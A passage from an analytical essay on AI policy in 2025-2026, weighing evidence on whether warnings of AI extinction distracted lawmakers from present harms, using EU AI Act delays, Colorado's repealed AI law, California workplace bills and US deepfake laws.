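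Only 28 of the 144 laws MultiState counted put duties on private companies, and most of those applied to particular industries or uses. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that just 26 of the 136 laws in an earlier MultiState count directly regulated AI companies. It was answering White House complaints that the states regulated too much, but the figure also lends support to critics who think the states regulated too little.

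Even the totals are uncertain. Stanford HAI found 150 state laws in 2025, and Brennen's centre at New York University found 159. Stanford HAI counts only laws whose text includes the words "artificial intelligence", so its count could miss a law against "synthetic media" that doesn't use those words.

The biggest gap is in protection against discrimination by algorithms, where Brennen describes the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad state protections. A critic could therefore accept all the figures on deepfakes and chatbots and still say that lawmakers neglected one of the main harms people worried about in 2023.

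### Europe's high-risk rules

The high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act include those used for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties for these systems deal partly with bias and were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028.

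The actual delay may be longer than 16 months. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years.

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on schedule in August 2026. The AI Act therefore now requires developers of frontier models to address catastrophic risks, but gives companies selling biased hiring software until the end of 2027 to comply. For critics of the 2023 debate, this is probably the best example in any law of lawmakers neglecting present harms.

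A more mundane explanation for the difference is that preparations were further along for general-purpose models. Their duties had already applied for a year, and the Commission had published its voluntary code for them in July 2025. Companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for technical standards, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise them. The Omnibus gives these two reasons for the postponement, and none of its 47 introductory paragraphs gives catastrophic risk as one.

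Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She has an obvious interest in saying so. But Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

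Companies had lobbied hard for more time. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, wanted the start delayed until at least 12 months after the standards or guidance were ready, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). Meta wanted the whole act paused, including the rules on its own general-purpose models. Verdict (2025) also mentions a letter from 46 chief executives and lobbying by the American government.

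The Commission had publicly insisted that it would not delay the act. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* says the change followed intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that national governments were worried too. By March 2026, the European Parliament's negotiators wanted to give companies more time, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

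The lobbying and the missing standards probably both contributed to the delay. Without standards, the companies had a good case for some delay, and lobbying may have determined how much they got. But the final dates are fixed, so companies will have less than the 12 months the trade associations wanted if the standards appear after December 2026.

The Commission had also proposed ending companies' duty to register systems in sensitive fields that they themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the member states restored the duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, though companies must provide less information under the final text. They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*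 traces the ban to a surge of such images, including some made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Companies have until December 2026 to comply with the ban.

Some people who wanted lighter rules were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, people could be having the same argument again before December 2027.

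### Colorado's two laws

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 despite "reservations". It was among the first state laws against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and medical care. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The law also required risk-management programmes, yearly assessments of a system's effects, and reports to the state attorney general when a system discriminated.

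None of this took effect. The start date was pushed back from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says will start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the assessments and the reports. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes what remains. A company must tell people when it has used automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they can correct mistakes in their data and in some cases ask a person to reconsider. Many industries likely to use such systems are exempt, and people cannot sue a company for breaking this law.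 Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026).

ArentFox Schiff says the legislature acted after criticism that the original duties would stifle innovation. Polis had called a special session in 2025 partly to consider changing the law. He also supported the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which his attorney general opposed. By May 2026 few legislators defended the old law. The repeal passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

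In April xAI had sued to overturn the original law, which dealt with discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Musk, xAI's owner, had signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047, so a critic could reasonably see in the suit the priorities that Gebru and her co-authors complained about. But xAI argued that the law violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and an AI developer also has an ordinary commercial reason to oppose a duty of care, whatever its owner thinks about extinction. Colorado also enacted no frontier law to replace the original.

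### Deepfakes, chatbots and dismissals

Narrower laws passed more easily. President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. It makes sharing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Congress has therefore legislated against a present harm but has passed no binding law on frontier models.

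The act is a limited victory because it does nothing about biased decisions or surveillance. It applies to people who share the images and platforms that host them, while the European ban also covers companies that sell the image-making systems without adequate safeguards. Passing the act doesn't show that victims are safer. Figures on how quickly platforms remove the images and how many people prosecutors charge would be better evidence.

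State laws on companion chatbots had support from both parties. Of the states that passed one in 2026, six were under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws left child safety to the states, which gave legislators who wanted to avoid conflict with the federal government a reason to work on chatbots and children rather than discrimination. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states passed, though he says child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025.

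California's law on dismissals took two attempts. The first bill, SB 7, would have regulated automated decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom called SB 7's restrictions "overly broad", objected to requiring notices about "even the most innocuous tools", and wanted to first see how forthcoming privacy rules worked.

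The governor treated catastrophic risks and worker protections in much the same way, although he approved a law about catastrophes and rejected one about workers in those two weeks, which looks like good evidence for the critics. He vetoed SB 1047 before signing the milder SB 53, and he vetoed SB 7 before signing a narrower workplace law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. On the day he vetoed SB 7, he also signed a law on companion chatbots.

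SB 947 applies from July 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). An employer may not fire or discipline anyone based solely on an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews, and the employer must tell the worker. The law doesn't cover hiring or independent contractors, both of which SB 7 would have covered. The state's labour commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce it, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

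The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 7, together with retailers and grocers, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. These businesses use AI to manage staff, so they had a lot to lose from a law on scheduling or dismissing people by computer, and little to gain from talk of extinction. The 2023 distraction argument was mostly about the companies that build AI, but a law on hiring or dismissal also has to overcome opposition from ordinary employers.

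### Staff and budgets

The critics have a better case about how quickly governments built new institutions. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* records that Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU had pledged their own by the Seoul summit the following May. Two years later, the EU was postponing its high-risk rules, partly because member states had been late to set up the authorities to enforce them.

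European governments did not necessarily put catastrophic risk first. The Omnibus doesn't list the countries that were late, and a pledge to create an institute commits a government to very little. An institute that tests models by agreement is also easier to set up than an authority with legal powers over every employer and bank in the country. To show that the institutes delayed the authorities, a critic would need to find officials or money that moved from the authorities to the institutes.

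On their face, American budgets don't support the charge that lawmakers neglected present harms. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has about $10 million a year, according to AP. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on workplace discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, each have hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But most of the work those two budgets pay for has nothing to do with AI. A fair comparison would need the number of people at each agency who work on AI cases, and how that number changed after 2023.

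In Europe the two kinds of work partly overlap. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus also makes the office responsible for most systems that companies build on their own models. An engineer hired to examine a frontier model could therefore also investigate a chatbot that harms its users. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, but sets no number.

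### Distraction, opposition or delay?

If warnings of extinction drew lawmakers away from present harms, protection against most of those harms should have suffered, especially in places that were working on frontier AI laws. If business opposition was the main obstacle, protection should be weak where it would cost many companies money and stronger where few people defend the practice. If the cause was ordinary delay, rules should arrive late but mostly intact.

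Business opposition is the explanation that best fits the American record. Laws against sexual deepfakes, which hardly anyone defends, passed easily. Duties to prevent discrimination, which would have affected employers, insurers and landlords, mostly failed or were narrowed. Delay alone can't explain the outcome in Colorado, where the main duties were dropped. It explains more in Europe, where most of the duties for high-risk systems survived with later dates.

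Companies also had more opportunities to make their case to Congress. By Stanford HAI's count, industry supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress that began in 2017 and 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while the academic share fell to 15 per cent. These figures don't show what the witnesses said, and a company might well have testified in favour of a rule.

The states that passed frontier laws also legislated on other AI issues. California enacted 20 AI laws in 2025, more than any other state, and New York enacted 10. This suggests that a legislature can handle more than one kind of danger at a time. But California is large, rich and unusually willing to regulate technology, and it might have passed a strong law on hiring if its legislators had spent less time on SB 1047 and SB 53.

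Neither the Omnibus nor Newsom's reported objections to SB 7 mentioned catastrophic risk, but that is also weaker evidence against distraction than it may seem. Distraction keeps bills off the agenda, so it would leave few traces in the reasons lawmakers gave for changing a law, and nobody would admit to dropping a discrimination bill because they were preoccupied with extinction. The omission does count against a cruder version of the charge, in which companies openly argue that present harms should wait because the real danger lies elsewhere.

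### A world without the warnings

To find out whether the warnings weakened these laws, a researcher would have to estimate what legislatures would have done without the warnings. Comparing the years before and after 2023 isn't enough, because ChatGPT's arrival changed so much else.

One could instead choose a single harm, such as discrimination in hiring, and score each state's law on whom it covers, what it requires, how large the penalties are and whether victims can sue. One could then compare legislatures that heard a lot about extinction, measured perhaps by hearings and frontier bills, with similar ones that heard little. If the first group's laws improved less after 2023, that would be evidence of distraction.

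Legislatures choose what to hear about, and legislators who worry about extinction may also be keener than most to regulate hiring. Comparing legislatures could therefore miss harm done by the warnings. Suppose the average score rises from 2 to 5 where extinction was a big subject and from 2 to 4 elsewhere. If the first group would have reached 6 without the warnings, distraction lowered its average by a point, even though its score rose more than the other group's.

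Records from inside a legislature might provide more direct evidence of distraction than any count of laws. A committee calendar could show that a discrimination bill lost its hearing to a frontier AI bill, and emails could show that a senator's only AI adviser had switched from working on the first bill to the second. A few such cases would not establish how common the problem was.
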